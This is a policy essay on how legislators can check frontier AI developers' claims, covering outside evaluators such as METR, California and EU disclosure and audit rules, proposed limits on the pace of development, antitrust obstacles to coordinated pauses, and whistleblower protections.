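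Legislators can change who checks such claims, what developers must disclose, who may slow them down, and how safely their employees can contradict them.

### Who checks the claims

METR's review of Anthropic shows how much an outsider can learn if a developer cooperates. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and read internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the review.

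METR's headline estimate, based only on Anthropic's models, was that test scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. The gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models. METR published both figures, but an executive who needed one number for a speech would have had no reason to mention the lower one.

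Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But according to the report, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement more than they should, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes, but they know what they are taking on trust. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them.

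A review like this ends after a few months. Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like access" so that they can verify safety practices, report incidents and examine how models are trained. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in much the same way. Anthropic has committed to providing this access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too.

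An embedded evaluator could compare the AGI timeline a chief executive gives in public with the one the company uses to plan its hiring and training runs, which nobody outside the company can do. Amodei's description of the evaluator's job doesn't include this comparison, so a legislator who wanted it would have to add it.

Evaluators may also get less access than the commitment suggests. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but thinks it hasn't fully held up in practice, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect. Bank regulation usually handles a similar problem by letting supervisors read nearly everything but restricting what they can publish. Doing the same for AI companies would give officials the facts, but investors and the public would still have to rely on the officials' account.

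On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws regulating AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 requires anyone selling covered AI audits in the state to register by 2029. Auditors can't have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they can't evaluate their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the previous twelve months. Each report must describe the audit's limitations. SB 813 creates a voluntary government credential for auditors who can show expertise in AI risks.

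Neither of California's new AI audit laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, requires a developer to have an audit, although Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 gives developers an incentive to have one, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from a model can treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive. Illinois' SB 315 goes further and provides for audits from 2028.

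The California laws also cover only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer followed every rule even if its chief executive was telling investors, without evidence, that AGI was a year away. Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked for recommendations on placing credentialed auditors inside frontier developers, where they would be closer to any evidence for such a claim.

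Auditors also need protection from the companies they audit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one mattered.

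AI evaluators still mostly depend on the developers they evaluate. METR could look at Anthropic's data only because Anthropic invited it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* alleges that METR gets some of its funding from an organisation with ties to Anthropic's leadership, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator. If that figure is right, Accenture would have a strong reason to avoid upsetting a client worth $200 million a year. A public fund, financed by a levy on frontier developers, could hire both evaluators so that Anthropic would not decide whether to renew their contracts.

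Few people both understand frontier AI and have no connection to the companies. A rule that excluded every evaluator with a former colleague at Anthropic or OpenAI might leave nobody capable of doing the work. Requiring evaluators to publish their funding and connections, and having a second team repeat some of their tests, seems more practical than demanding perfect independence.

### What developers must disclose

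California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report incidents. Anthropic backed both laws and the Illinois bill, according to The Decoder, but by June Amodei was arguing that transparency was no longer enough and that outside testing of models before release should be mandatory.

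SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company's tests showed that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, the company couldn't tell the public that there was no such danger. An executive's forecast of AGI by 2028 probably falls outside this rule, because it concerns what models will be able to do rather than the risk of catastrophe. Investors mostly have to rely on securities law to challenge false forecasts.

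The European Union has stronger powers. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used for training. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations pose systemic risk, and their developers have extra duties such as testing and incident reporting. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would have annual revenue of $68 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

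Final training runs usually account for a small share of a developer's compute, so outsiders who know how much compute was used to train a released model still learn little about what most of the developer's compute is for. It isn't clear that any law requires a developer to report how it divides its compute among customers, experiments, final training runs and safety research. A legislature could require a quarterly report of chip-hours by use.

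| Use of chips | What the figure would help to check |
|---|---|
| Paying customers | Whether sales justify a request for more capacity |
| Free users | How much growth comes from people who may never pay |
| Final training runs | Whether a promised slowdown reduced training |
| Experiments | How much spending depends on future breakthroughs |
| AI used by the developer's own staff | Whether AI is taking over research, as the developer says |
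| Safety research, under a published definition | Whether the developer has kept a pledge such as OpenAI's 20 per cent |

METR's review shows why such data would be useful. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. METR could rule out this obvious alternative explanation because Anthropic had shown it data that other outsiders don't have.

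Developers will object that rivals could infer their plans from the figures, since a sudden rise in training compute, for example, might reveal that a new model was coming. Regulators could reduce this risk by receiving the figures immediately and publishing them a year later, or by publishing only an industry total. OpenAI has already shown investors documents of this kind, and large investors can ask for them as a condition of funding even if the law doesn't require them.

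A company can comply with a disclosure rule and still reveal very little. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and he sees the framework as the document for the law and the policy as the one "for real". Compute reports would have the same weakness unless the regulator wrote the definitions, kept them fixed from year to year, and checked a sample of the records.

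Congress could still override, or preempt, the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in the summer and found that it covered preemption in far more detail than how to measure danger or who would assess it. The framework would therefore have removed existing rules before their replacements existed.

Anthropic has been inconsistent on whether federal law should override state laws. A draft Anthropic bill that came to light in October would have overridden them, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight regardless of what it writes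 in its essays. The company may have changed its position in November, and the text of the next bill it supports will show whether it did.

OpenAI has a similar problem. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts. A law requiring developers to publish their positions on each AI bill, including those they take through trade associations, would make such contradictions easier to find. Federal legislation has largely stalled, but in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027.

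### Who may slow the spending

The US government has already held back AI models without a law written for the purpose. In summer 2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. These decisions affected who could use finished models but didn't stop either company from buying chips or training new models.

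By late July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter with a broader request. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers were asking for mechanisms to use later and didn't call for anyone to slow down now. That made the letter easier to sign, and easier for their employers to support without changing anything.

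Amodei's September essay turned the idea into three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic would take only the first step alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that although developers increasingly agree they may need to slow down, none thinks it can risk going first. Altman and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's essay. Musk responded only "Dario is right", which didn't commit him to any policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes.

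In November, Anthropic slowed down a little on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he announced several voluntary measures alongside five principles for legislation. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. It also moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and planned to move over a hundred more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Diario TI reports that Amodei presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

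Two of the five principles would slow research directly. One is a "speed limit" that would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve later frontier models, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

The effect of waiting to use a new model depends on how much it helps. Suppose researchers could develop the next model in 120 days with the newest one's help, but would work half as fast with the older one. During a 90-day wait, they would finish work that would have taken 45 days with the newest model. The rest would take another 75 days, so the project would take 165 days instead of 120.

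| Length of wait | Delay if the new model doubles research speed | Delay if it raises research speed by 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 days | about 1 day |
| 60 days | 30 days | about 5 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | about 8 days |

The rule therefore restrains developers most when AI is speeding up research most, which is when Amodei thinks people need time to examine it. But a developer could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none large enough to trigger it. Someone other than the developer would have to decide what counts as "much more capable".

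The other principle would let an official agency block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute but didn't propose specific thresholds. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also focuses on capability, defining pacing as influencing when AI above a given capability level appears in a particular country.

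Neither principle would directly limit how much compute a developer could buy. A reasonable argument against such a limit is that people keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as recent estimates suggest, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of nine times as much training after two years. But regulators can count chips and electricity before a training run begins, when they can only estimate what the resulting model will be able to do. A cap could also tighten each year to offset better algorithms.

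Developers that agreed to slow down could break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to train fewer models, a court might treat them as rivals restricting output, like two oil companies agreeing to pump less. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the law might prevent even the verified, coordinated pause that Anthropic suggested in June.

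A good motive might not protect developers from antitrust law if they agree to buy fewer chips. In 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous construction. The Court ruled that the Sherman Act doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Courts are usually more tolerant of common technical standards, so an agreement to run the same safety tests would be easier to defend.

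*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper, describes four ways for developers to pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. They could respond individually to public pressure, agree to pause together, or let one auditor test everyone's models, or the law could require the tests and the pause. The joint pause and the shared auditor involve agreements among rivals, so they carry the most legal risk. A law largely avoids that risk, because each developer would be obeying the government rather than a competitor. Rivals can also lobby together for such a law, since American courts generally protect joint appeals to the government.

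OpenAI published its own plan within hours of Amodei's second essay. Diario TI reports that the plan relies on standards agreed among companies and gives the government no specific role. Without some official approval, this approach is the most exposed to competition law, at least if the standards limit how fast companies can develop AI.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which isn't legally binding and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts California's new laws with the self-regulation that executives endorsed in Washington. Still, because the companies signed publicly, legislators can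 ask each one who its auditor is and which directors sit on the committee.

Critics from different sides object to letting the leading companies set the pace. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's proposals would create a cartel, because established companies can afford regulation and new ones can't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares.

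Amodei replies that his rules would apply only to frontier developers. That would protect a start-up building a medical chatbot, but not one trying to overtake Anthropic. Which companies benefit depends on the type of limit. A freeze on buying chips would favour whichever company had the most when it began. A safety threshold for the most capable models would hold back the leader first and give the others time to catch up, although they would then have to meet the same threshold. Legislators can therefore ask which company a proposed limit would stop first, and be more suspicious of a company that supports a limit it would never reach.

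Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a different objection in September, saying "We can't pause" because China wouldn't. Amodei shares part of this concern, since he opposes letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But he thinks American developers are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If that's right, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. Trump rejected the September proposal too, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's *Global Times* as calling it an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Neither response makes the third step look likely soon, though the two governments have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

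### Who protects employees who disagree

An employee may be the only person who could know that a company's public forecast differs from its private one. Whether they can safely tell anyone depends on what they report, whom they tell, and what job they have.

California's SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people within the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the main protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on a sales team who found evidence of such a danger might not qualify. The European Union's whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August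 2026.

The SEC's whistleblower rules weren't designed for employees who think the chief executive is exaggerating how soon AGI will arrive, but they can apply. If the company gave investors a date that contradicted its own planning documents, an employee could report it to the SEC as possible securities fraud. The rules prohibit companies from using confidentiality agreements to prevent such reports, and the SEC can pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in cases above $1 million. An employee would have much less protection if the executive gave the same date only to journalists or a legislative committee.

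In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism over risks, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from 2025, would protect reports of AI security vulnerabilities and dangers more broadly than SB 53 does.

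Companies can reasonably reply that employees know secrets worth billions of dollars, and that a worried researcher could leak something that helps a rival or a hostile government. This is a good argument against protecting every disclosure to the press, but a much weaker one against protecting reports to a regulator that must keep them confidential. A regulator can also compare a complaint with what an embedded evaluator has seen, which would help protect a company from a false accusation.

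The prospect of losing shares can keep employees quiet even where the law protects those who raise concerns. Suppose a researcher will receive $4 million in shares over the next two years if she stays. If she thinks raising a concern carries a 10 per cent chance of losing her job, her expected loss is $400,000. Even if her warning would save investors or the public far more than that, she would receive little or none of the benefit.

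Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to take back departing employees' shares if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. After the terms became public, it said it would not take back vested shares, and it released most former employees from their promises. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already refused to sign. A law could make the change permanent and extend it to every developer by forbidding companies to cancel people's shares, or exclude them from share sales, for making a protected report.

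Once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares on the stock exchange, the company will have less control over whether they get paid for shares they already own. They will still lose unvested shares if they leave. Many will also own shares that fall in value if investors lose faith in rapid progress, so an employee who warns that the company is exaggerating is speaking against their own financial interest.

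Speaking as a group may protect employees better than any of these laws, because Anthropic and its rivals could dismiss one researcher fairly easily but would struggle to do without 1,200.

### Questions for a new claim

Suppose the head of a frontier developer tells a legislative committee, "We expect AGI within five years, so we need approval for this data centre." A legislator could ask these questions in order, because each answer makes the next easier to judge.

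1. What exactly will the system be able to do? If the answer is "most economically valuable work", the legislator should ask whether that means work measured by wages, hours or tasks, and whether the system will merely be capable of it or will actually be doing it. A definition that someone else wrote beforehand is best.
2. How likely is it, and what would show before the deadline that the forecast is going wrong? "Sixty per cent, and by the end of next year our models should finish month-long projects without help" is an answer the committee can check. If there is no such sign, the claim is what Belsunces Gonçalves calls nearly impossible to verify in the present.
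3. Does the company use the same date in its own plans and in what it tells investors? The committee can ask for the documents, in confidence if necessary. If the company plans to repay its data-centre loans over fifteen years from ordinary sales, that doesn't disprove the forecast, but the executive should explain why the plan doesn't depend on it.
4. Which evidence can an outsider reproduce, and what has the company withheld? The legislator should find out who paid the evaluator, what the evaluator could see, and whether the company could edit the report.
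5. What will the data centre be used for in its first two years? If 80 per cent of its chips will serve existing customers, the committee can judge most of the request on sales figures and local effects, and hardly needs to consider AGI. If 80 per cent will go to experiments, the forecast matters much more.
6. What do people with less to gain expect under the same definition? If they expect a much later date, the executive should be able to name the evidence that they haven't seen or have misjudged.
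7. What result would make the company buy less compute? The committee can write the answer into the approval, for example by permitting the second half of the site only if the first half meets an agreed target.

The answer to the fourth question can change a legislator's estimate far more than the original claim. In the earlier example, the claim left the legislator thinking that AGI within five years was about 23 per cent likely. Suppose an independent evaluator then confirmed a test result that was three times as likely if AGI was that close as if it was not. The probability would rise to about 47 per cent. If the company refused to let anyone check the result, the legislator could reasonably stay near 23 per cent and decide on the data centre as if it were for any other business.
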